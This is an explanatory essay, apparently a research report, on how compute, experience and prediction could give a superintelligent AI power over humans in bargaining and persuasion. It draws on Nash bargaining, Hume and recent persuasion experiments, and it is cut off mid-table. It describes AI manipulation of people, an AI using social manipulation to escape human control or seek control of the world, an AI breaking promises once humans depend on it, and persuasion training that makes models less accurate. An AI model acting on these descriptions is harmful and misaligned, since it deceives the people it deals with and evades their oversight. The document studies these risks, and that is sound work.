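# Compute, experience and prediction as sources of power asymmetry between superintelligent AI and humans, and what they mean for human bargaining position

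## What the three advantages are and what a bargaining position is

A superintelligent AI is one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and persuasion. No such system exists yet, but philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked for years what one could get people to do and what people could get from it. The answers depend heavily on three advantages it would probably have: it could compute faster than people, learn from far more interactions than any person has had, and predict people better than they could predict it.

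The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known definition of the word: any mind that thinks far better than people do in almost every field that matters. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, calls this "provocative but fuzzy" and recommends studying the danger through narrower tasks that researchers already understand. Examining compute, experience and prediction separately is one way to follow that advice.

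### Compute, experience and prediction

Compute means the computing resources an AI can use, which determine how fast it runs, how many copies run at once and how many options it can examine. Experience is what a system has learned from past data and interactions, including those of its copies. Prediction is forecasting what a particular person, group or institution will believe, accept or do.

Imagine an AI that negotiates rents for a landlord. More compute lets it work through thousands of possible replies between two messages. More experience gives it a record of how earlier tenants answered similar offers. Better prediction lets it foresee that this tenant, whose daughter has just started at the school across the road, will pay £80 more a month rather than move. The advantages strengthen one another, but an AI can have one without the others. A very fast system that had never dealt with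 tenants would search many replies and judge them badly, and a huge record of tenants in general might not be enough to predict this one. The advantages also have different limits. A company can buy more compute, but experience of people has to come from people, through the records they leave or the conversations they have. Prediction is limited because some of what people do is close to random.

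Bostrom instead classified superintelligence by how it surpasses humans, and *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes three types. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought any one type could eventually produce the others.

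Speed and collective superintelligence are largely matters of compute. According to the same summary, digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and pass signals about two million times faster, and an operator can copy a digital mind at will. More speed and more minds have different effects. A person thinking and acting at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Some digital minds could also share memories, so each copy would gain the others' experience. Quality superintelligence doesn't fit neatly under any of the three advantages. It might find a move in a negotiation that no amount of fast, well-informed, human-style thinking would find.

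Bostrom also treated skill with people as a strategic asset. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it favours. An AI that lacked this skill might build it if it were good enough at AI research. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites an argument by the researcher Kaj Sotala that manipulating a few people in powerful positions could lead to catastrophe.

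The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to a man with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. The objection means that anyone who thinks an advantage in compute, experience or prediction would give an AI power over people has to explain how. It does not show that superintelligence would be harmless.

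### Persuasion and manipulation

Influence over people is one such explanation. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. If an AI gets a minister to change course by showing them a sound calculation, it has persuaded the minister without manipulation. It would be manipulation if the AI invented the figures, or waited to raise the matter until the minister was too tired to check them.

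An AI could be better than people at both honest persuasion and manipulation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces a possible persuasive advantage to greater knowledge, better reasoning, stronger skills of psychological manipulation and a willingness to ignore ethical boundaries. Honest advocates and liars can both use knowledge and reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, an AI might build trust and then give a small nudge to someone choosing between two actions. In another, it might win over a dictator by offering technology or political advantage in return for help. If that offer is genuine, it involves no deception, so a ban on manipulation alone would not cover it, even though the trade would be terrible for everybody else.

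Deference is harder to classify. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) uses the term "cognitive supremacy" for AI assistants being significantly smarter than their users on nearly every front, and warns that many people would then defer to them blindly, as people often do with perceived experts. Deferring to a better-informed adviser is often sensible, and an assistant that earned its users' trust by being right hasn't deceived them. But users who defer out of habit stop checking the advice themselves. If the assistant later recommends something that serves an interest other than the user's, and conceals that interest, it needs hardly any skill to manipulate them.

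### Surplus, disagreement point and bargaining power

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, studies cases where two parties would both gain from an agreement but each would prefer a different one. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains it with a house sale. Aruna will sell for anything above £50,000, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, which is what the parties gain in total by agreeing. If both are equally impatient, they will probably settle on £60,000. If Mohan is desperate for a house and Aruna is in no hurry, the price may go to £69,000. Aruna then has more bargaining power, which is the share of the surplus a party captures through advantages such as patience, speed and commitment.

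The disagreement point is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. To show its effect, Muthoo supposes that the housing market might pick up during the haggling. The talks would then collapse and both would deal with other people, leaving Aruna £3,000 better off and Mohan £7,000. Neither will now accept a smaller gain from the other, so the price has to fall between £53,000 and £63,000. An even split of the remaining £10,000 puts it at £58,000. Mohan haggles no better than before but pays £2,000 less, because Mohan's fallback is worth more than Aruna's. A bargaining position, then, is the range of terms a party can expect, given what each side can do if there is no agreement.

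The mathematician John Nash gave the problem its standard solution. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented each party's satisfaction by a number, its utility, with zero for the outcome in which the two do not cooperate. Nash then laid down conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- No other available deal would make both parties better off.
- Striking out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves their choice unchanged.
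- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.

The only deal that meets all of these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. To prove this, we can rescale the units of utility, which are arbitrary, so that this deal is worth 1 to each party. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing it with the first deal by lottery would give a larger product. We can therefore draw a symmetrical square that contains every available deal and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every deal in the square were available, the deal worth 1 to each party would be the only one that is symmetrical and wastes nothing. Since that deal is available, removing the unavailable deals doesn't change the choice. Where the parties can pay each other in money, and value it in proportion to the amount,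 the rule gives them equal profit.

Nash acknowledged that he idealised bargaining by assuming that the bargainers are equally skilled, that each fully knows the other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without consent. A superintelligent AI dealing with people would strain all three assumptions, because it would be the better bargainer, would know more about people's preferences than they knew about its own, and could affect their well-being without their consent.

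Later theorists relaxed the assumption of equal skill. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the resulting version to humans and AI. Write *p* for the AI's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. The agreement is the deal that maximises

(human gain)^(1 − *p*) × (AI gain)^*p*

where each gain is measured from the disagreement point. With *p* at one half this is Nash's original rule. The formula looks forbidding, but as *How to Add Apples and Pears* explains, when the gains are in comparable units it amounts to dividing the surplus in fixed proportions: the AI gets the fraction *p* and humans get the rest.

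Suppose that cooperation between humans and an AI yields 100 units, and that if talks fail humans get 40 and the AI gets 20. These fallback amounts are the disagreement point. The surplus from cooperating is 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. An equal split of the surplus leaves humans with 60 and the AI with 40. If the AI captures 90% of the surplus, humans get 44 and the AI gets 56. However hard the AI bargains, well-informed humans will not accept less than 40, because they would do better by refusing. They lose that protection if their fallback gets worse. If humans would get only 10 without a deal, the surplus grows to 70, and even an equal split leaves them with 45. If the AI takes 90% of the surplus, they get 17.

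### Who the parties are

None of this requires formal talks. Mohseni's use of the theory requires that humans and AI can have different preferences, that each one's actions affect how the other fares, and that the division of resources depends on what each would have if cooperation stopped. "Preferences" here summarise what a party reliably does, so the term implies nothing about an AI's inner life. Disagreement could mean war, or only that people stop supplying labour and chips and the AI stops supplying whatever it produces. If the AI is a tool with no goals of its own, whoever controls it, such as a company or a government, takes its place in the example, and the 44 units are what everyone else gets.

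Mohseni also separates the disagreement point from what people had before AI existed. If humans had 50 units before AI and would get 40 by refusing a deal, they would still accept 44. Both sides would then have freely agreed to a deal that left humans worse off than if the AI had never arrived. Whether that happens depends a good deal on human leverage, the ability to withhold something the AI needs or to make it worse off.

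Bargaining theory may be of little use when one side is far more powerful than the other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* deliberately limits its bargaining model to AI with roughly human-level power. Goldstein writes that such models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. In the example above, an AI that could secure all 100 units alone would gain nothing from a deal, unless it cared how humans fared.

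### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described this situation in 1751. In *Of Justice*, he argues that rules of justice and property exist because they are useful, and lapse where they would serve no purpose, for instance where everyone has more than enough of everything. He then imagines a species living among humans, rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment. Hume thought our humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing against our will and would have to give up whatever we wanted, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on what we did. *Hume on Resentment* notes that the creatures are rational enough to obey, hand over their possessions and resent their position, yet they neither take part in the conventions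 of justice nor benefit from them.

With superintelligent AI, humans would be the weaker species. Their disagreement point would be whatever the AI chose to leave them, and the compassion Hume described would have to come from the AI's alignment, meaning how much weight its goals give to what humans want. Humans would not start in this position, because an AI that turned against them would at first depend on human industry for energy and hardware, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out. They could end up in it later, and the AI might then break a promise it made while it still needed them.

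Hume says animals are plainly in the position the thought experiment describes, but his other examples fit it less neatly. Europeans were "tempted" to imagine that the peoples they colonised were in it too, and abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them, so a strong party can do great harm just by overrating its superiority. Men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but Hume thought women could commonly make up for having less force by persuasion, winning a share of society's rights through social skill and charm. People could not count on persuasion against a superintelligent AI, because the AI would probably be better at that too.

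An advantage in compute, experience or prediction could therefore worsen the terms people get in two ways. It could change what they believe and choose, so that they settle for 44 when they could have held out for 60, or accept 30 because they wrongly think they have no fallback. It could also change what each side can do without the other, in which case people might understand their situation and still have to take the worse deal.

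## How computing power becomes influence

Suppose the landlord buys the rent-negotiating AI a thousand times more compute. The AI could think and write faster, so that a tenant gets a long, considered reply within seconds. It could run more copies of itself and negotiate with every tenant in the city at once. Or it could spend the compute on search, drafting a thousand replies to one tenant, forecasting how well each would work, and sending only the most promising. Speed, copies and search all use the same chips, but they help the landlord in different ways and stop being useful at different points.

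### How many agents the chips could run

An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. The world's capacity to run agents is growing faster than its raw computing power. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li's November 2026 analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that across all AI chips sold so far, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The two figures differ because agents keep long records of their work in memory, so a chip's memory and its connections to other chips matter as well as its raw computing power.

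*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the analysis, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for growth in agent capacity. It adds that real performance can fall well short of the estimates. When Epoch AI checked its method against a working model, Kimi K3, one of Nvidia's newest chips managed about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Agent capacity per chip rose eightfold from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300, and the next step should multiply it by about 2.2. But the industry is still selling more computing power every quarter, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the growth in quarterly sales at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

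*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips that manufacturers can make through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. Delays in building data centres could reduce those numbers. In the persuasion experiments described below, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, one agent could hold about a hundred conversations a day, and a hundred million agents could hold 10 billion a day, more than one for every person alive.

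The cost of using AI is falling. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, a persuasion campaign that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn that the trend may not last, and that contests between opponents may always require the newest and most expensive models.

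Running more copies of an AI helps it reach people more than it helps it outthink them. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents working in parallel mostly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether, though Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than one would like. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog *Noahpinion*, noted that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. He was also unsure how much Naam's argument matters while the underlying models keep improving.

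For influence, it may not matter much either way, because persuading a million people is largely a million separate tasks, which an AI can easily divide among its copies. Copies also give an AI an advantage over a human negotiator when people decide together. A lobbyist with a day to spend at a city council has to choose which members to see, while an AI could talk to all of them at once, and each copy could know what every other member had just said.

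### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much speed matters. It reports four preregistered experiments, for which the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuading AIs were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told these models to give plenty of information, because earlier work had found that this changed the most minds.

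The researchers worked to find good human persuaders and make them try hard. The table shows how many percentage points each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; bonuses of about £8 per conversation; 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
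| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; a week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; bonuses of about £8.50 per conversation; 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | As above, with bonuses of about £10 per conversation, more paid research and 8 hours' coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople were the best performers among 1,154 people in a three-week persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose which proposals everyone would argue for. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

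Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, and even the highest, for one of the coached debaters, was 4 points below the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. But every persuader was a stranger to the person they were talking to, and a friend or family doctor might do better. An experienced salesperson or politician might too.

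### What happened when the AI slowed down

Throughput is the rate at which a party produces words and information in a conversation. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI took less than a second to write about 294.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both ends. They invited debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They returned to the task with longer messages and 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which may have been chance. (The AI's lead over them before coaching was 6.0 points when measured within the first experiment alone. The 4.6 in the table pools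 three experiments.)

The researchers also made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to roughly the debaters' average length. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The AI's lead disappeared under the handicap, so it probably hadn't been winning through better arguments or a more agreeable manner. Word for word, it was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and it beat them by saying far more. The unrestricted AI produced about 1,900 words per conversation, and the coached debaters fewer than 300. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The chat platform also slowed the humans down, since they couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers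 might have come closer to matching the AI.

The content of the extra words seems to matter. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the handicapped one made about 12. People who talked to the handicapped AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell almost twice as far as their ratings of how understood they felt. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. This part of the evidence is only a correlation, because they never varied the number of claims by itself.

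Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. A tenant who receives 37 claims about the local housing market in 14 minutes can't check them, and may agree to a higher rent because of several that are wrong.

### The donation experiment

People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

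Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, a lead of 14.7p for the AI. (Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, reports a lead of 10.8p from an earlier version of the paper.) The stakes were very small, since nobody could lose more than £1, which the researchers had just given them. The researchers also didn't slow the AI down in this experiment, so it's unclear whether throughput explains the donations.

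The effects faded within months. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. They asked about the policy proposals again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that can run many copies of itself could talk to the same people repeatedly, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether this would sustain the effect or add to it. It is also unclear how far persuasion in paid experiments carries over to ordinary life.

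### The value of search

An AI can still choose better messages when sending more of them wouldn't help. To estimate the benefit, suppose it drafts many messages whose effects on a particular person follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so most drafts are about average and a few are much better or worse. The standard deviation measures how widely the effects spread.

If the AI knew the effect of every draft exactly, it would send the best one. The best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical draft, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 better. A real AI has to rely on forecasts. Let *r* be the correlation between its forecasts and the true effects, where 1 means perfect forecasts and 0 means useless ones. A draft with an outstanding forecast usually owes part of that forecast to error, so its true effect tends to be closer to average. If the forecasts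 are normally distributed too, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to *r*:

expected gain = *r* × (spread of the effects) × (average height of the best of *n* drafts, in standard deviations)

The table gives the gain in standard deviations.

| Drafts | Perfect forecasts | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

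Ten drafts with good forecasts (*r* = 0.9) score 1.4, while 10,000 drafts with poor forecasts (*r* = 0.3) score 1.2. The AI with poor forecasts would need about 300,000 drafts to catch up. Each tenfold increase in compute also adds less than the one before. The value of search therefore depends heavily on how well the AI predicts people, and writing more drafts doesn't improve those predictions.

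*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search on real people. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to forecast how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading AI produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest forecast. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, whose weights anyone can download, but only 0.6 points to that of leading commercial models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less, which would mean a smaller spread in the formula and so less gain from picking the best reply.

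Searching among drafts improved the open models at least as much as a large increase in training would have. In the same experiments, models trained with ten times more compute were about 1.6 points more persuasive on average. That gain was uncertain for commercial models, where differences in the later stages of training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. Choosing among drafts raised the effect of one open model, small enough to run on modest hardware, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the older GPT-4o version.

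The table understates the value of a wide search if a few messages are far more effective than a bell curve allows. It overstates that value if the forecasts are least reliable for unusual messages, because a search through 10,000 drafts will tend to find the ones that the forecaster overrates most. Long plans are even harder to get right. If an AI correctly predicts how people will respond to each step 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a plan that needs ten correct forecasts in a row will work about 35% of the time.

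### Attention, opponents and slow feedback

Reading speed limits how much text an AI can use to persuade someone. At 250 words a minute, the AI's average reply in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues takes about 70 seconds to read. A reply ten times as long would take 12 minutes, and most people would skim it or give up. In text, AI may therefore already be close to the limit of what throughput alone can achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out what matters most. They also point out that a persuasive AI has to reach its audience, and that platforms may tighten the checks on who can send messages to whom. Participants in the experiments were paid to stay in the conversation, but most people outside them can leave at any time.

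The people an AI tries to influence could have AI too. Genewein and colleagues expect attackers and defenders in areas such as cybersecurity to increase their use of AI together, and the same could happen with persuasion. The tenant's own assistant could check all 37 claims before the tenant had finished reading them. A defender with modestly less compute would be at little disadvantage when searching for the best option. An AI that can examine 100 options does about three-quarters as well as one that can examine 1,000, if both forecast equally well. The disadvantage is larger when compute is used to run copies, because ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies and reach ten times as many people.

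Compute is also very unevenly spread. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI (2026). Control of chips can itself give leverage. Equal access wouldn't be enough to make persuasion fair, because the companies that build the models could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, as the 2026 persuasion paper notes. Protecting people from a superintelligent AI would be harder still. A weaker assistant might miss the manipulation, and people who relied on a second superintelligent AI for protection would have to be able to trust that one.

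More compute doesn't make the world respond faster. Hackenburg and colleagues had to wait months to find out how much of the AI's effect would last, and a thousand copies of the AI could not have shortened the wait. Copies do help when results come quickly and there are many people to try things on. An AI could test 10,000 opening lines in the morning and know by that night which ones get replies. It can't do that with a two-year treaty negotiation that will happen only once with a particular government, so it has to rely on what it has learned from earlier dealings with people.

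## What an AI could learn from millions of dealings with people

People who negotiate for a living improve by reading, doing deals and seeing how they turn out, rehearsing with colleagues, and getting to know regular clients. An AI can gain experience in all of these ways, on a scale no person could match.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote. The text includes advice columns, haggling on forums and complaints about landlords, so the model learns a good deal about tenants before it deals with any. But a forum post about threatening to move out often ends before the landlord replies, leaving out the outcome. Developers can fill that gap by recording many conversations along with their results, such as the final rent and whether the tenant stayed, and training the model further to favour whatever worked.

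An AI can also practise on simulated people. In *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, the technologist Louis Rosenberg gives the example of DeepNash, a Google DeepMind system that learned to bluff human players at the board game Stratego. DeepNash practised against itself, which worked because a computer can reproduce Stratego's rules exactly. Nobody can write down exact rules for how a tenant behaves, but a second model can play the tenant. The landlord's AI can then rehearse a million negotiations overnight, though some of the tricks it learns will work only on that model.

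Memory of individual users is simpler. The operator stores notes on earlier conversations, and the AI rereads them when the same person comes back.

### Sharing what each copy learns

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues that this gives digital minds a large advantage over people. Nobody can copy a brain's connections into another brain, so a teacher has to produce words and examples for a pupil to imitate, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". Identical digital copies can each study different data, work out how they would change their weights, and then all adopt the average change:

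new weights = old weights + (sum of the changes the copies propose) ÷ (number of copies)

With the simplest training method, copies that start with the same weights can each take one step on an equal share of the data, and the average of their changes will exactly match the change one copy would have made after studying all of it. If the copies train separately for longer, their weights diverge and averaging works less well. Developers already train large models across thousands of chips by averaging changes in roughly this way. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

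In a 2026 podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimated that AI copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits each time they shared weight changes. If a written word carries about 10 bits, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 760 years to take in as much. This comparison may overstate the machines' advantage, because a trillion bits of weight changes may contain far less than a trillion bits of useful knowledge.

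*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a critique on the Korean news site OhmyNews, objects that Hinton gives the public the false impression that models learn from users as they talk. The weights of today's models generally stay fixed while people use them, and developers do most of the training before they release a new version. A chatbot that seems to learn during a conversation is usually rereading what the user said earlier. The critique also asks what would happen if one copy's learning strengthened a connection that another's weakened.

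The last objection is weak, since ordinary training combines conflicting changes all the time. The point about timing is good, because a lesson that one copy learns may not reach the others' weights for months, although the operator could put it in a shared file the same day. But that delay matters little for lessons about people that stay true for years, and a future system might avoid it.

Suppose half of all tenants would accept a certain rent rise. An estimate of that share based on *n* tenants' responses will typically be off by about √(0.25 ÷ *n*), which is 11 percentage points for a landlord who has tried the rise on 20 tenants and 0.05 points for an AI with pooled data on a million. Nobody needs to know the average that precisely, but the AI could split the million tenants into a thousand groups of a thousand, by income, children's ages and distance from work, and still typically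 estimate each group's share to within about 1.6 points. The landlord with 20 tenants may have only one who resembles the tenant they are negotiating with.

### The advantages of the repeat player

Experience can improve a bargaining position without making anyone cleverer. The legal scholar Marc Galanter (1974) explains how in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, an essay about American courts. He distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who fight many similar cases. Someone injured in a car crash is a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player.

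The repeat player knows the usual terms and often wrote them. Galanter's examples are the standard contract and the security deposit, which a tenant may first encounter on the day of signing. The landlord has seen which clauses tenants question, which they ignore and which a court will enforce.

A repeat player can also absorb individual losses. Suppose a tenant has a 60% chance of winning back a £2,000 deposit in court. Leaving legal costs aside, the claim is worth £1,200 on average, but a tenant who can't risk getting nothing may settle for £800. A company with 1,000 separate disputes like this one faces little overall risk. If it fought them all, it would expect to pay £1.2 million, and 19 times out of 20 the total would be within about £60,000 of that. Settling them all at £800 would save it £400,000 on average. The company can get these terms without better lawyers or a stronger case,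 because it can spread its risk across many disputes and the tenant can't.

Over time, the repeat player can shape the rules. It can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones likely to set a helpful precedent, while one-shotters generally take the money because they don't expect to be back. Galanter cites a study of disputes between American car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide every later dispute. A repeat player's reputation also helps. A company known never to improve its first offer has a reason to refuse even when giving way would be cheaper this once, and the other side knows it.

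An AI that dealt with the public would be a repeat player in almost every conversation, and perhaps a more disciplined one than a human organisation. Galanter notes that insurers take some large cases to trial when settling would be better for the company, because approving the settlement could damage an employee's career. Copies of an AI have no careers to protect, though their goals could differ from their operator's in other ways.

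Galanter calls his essay's claims speculative, and its evidence doesn't separate experience from money. One study it cites, of 7,900 civil cases in three cities, found that businesses and governments won more often as plaintiffs than individuals did, but they were usually richer too. Galanter's own example of a repeat player who gains very little is the destitute alcoholic, who is often in court but lacks the means to plan for the long run. *A Classic at 25*, a later reply to Galanter, argues that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in life. An AI's experience would probably be worth most to an operator that was already rich.

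### Training an AI to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) measures what an AI can gain from such experience. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations lasted an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes.

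The researchers used the first conversations to train models for later ones, because the before-and-after ratings showed how far each person had moved. In the simpler of two methods, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. For the other, the search among drafts described above, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a "reward model" to predict how persuasive each reply would be.

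The table compares these methods with the other changes that the researchers tested.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
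| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times more compute in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the AI information about the person | 0.4 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.3 (possibly chance) |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% in relative terms, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Imitation probably failed because the model copied everything in successful conversations, including what had nothing to do with their success. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations.

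Experience can partly make up for limited compute, as it did for the small open model that matched an older version of GPT-4o. Even so, the reward model could probably have performed better. It could select only among replies written under the same instructions, so it could never switch from storytelling to statistics when a listener seemed bored.

Some textbook persuasion methods made AIs less persuasive. Campaigners have had success with deep canvassing (drawing out a person's views at length before arguing) and moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values), but AIs that used either method did worse than AIs told only to be as persuasive as they could. AIs told to use facts did best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

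### More persuasive and less accurate

Overall, another AI judged 81% of the AIs' claims accurate, and Hackenburg and colleagues checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. But most of the changes that made the AIs more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 points. Imitation raised their accuracy by about 5 points but hardly affected persuasion.

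The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions used. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. Almost 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from AISI, the British government institute that helped run the experiments, suggests that an AI trying to pack in facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts to use weaker material. If so, an AI that learns from results could become less truthful without anyone asking it to lie, because nothing in its training penalised false claims.

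### Rosenberg's seven asymmetries

Rosenberg lists seven ways in which a person talking to an AI agent is at a disadvantage. Rosenberg bases them on what the technology can do or soon will, and doesn't measure their effects. The table pairs each argument with the closest result from the persuasion experiments.

| Asymmetry | Rosenberg's argument | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The agent knows the user's age, tastes and politics, and the user knows nothing about the agent | Personal information added 0.4 points |
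| Emotional | The agent can read faces and voices, and its own expressions are fabricated | None, because the conversations were in text |
| Continuity | The platform learns which tactics work on each user, while its agents can look like strangers every time | None |
| Information | The agent can cite more facts than the user can check | Telling the AI to use facts added 2.3 points |
| Strategic | Developers can train the agent in sales, negotiation and psychology | The reward model added 2.3 points to open models, but two established human techniques backfired |
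| Intelligence | The agent will be able to out-reason and out-plan the user | Ten times more training compute added 1.6 points |
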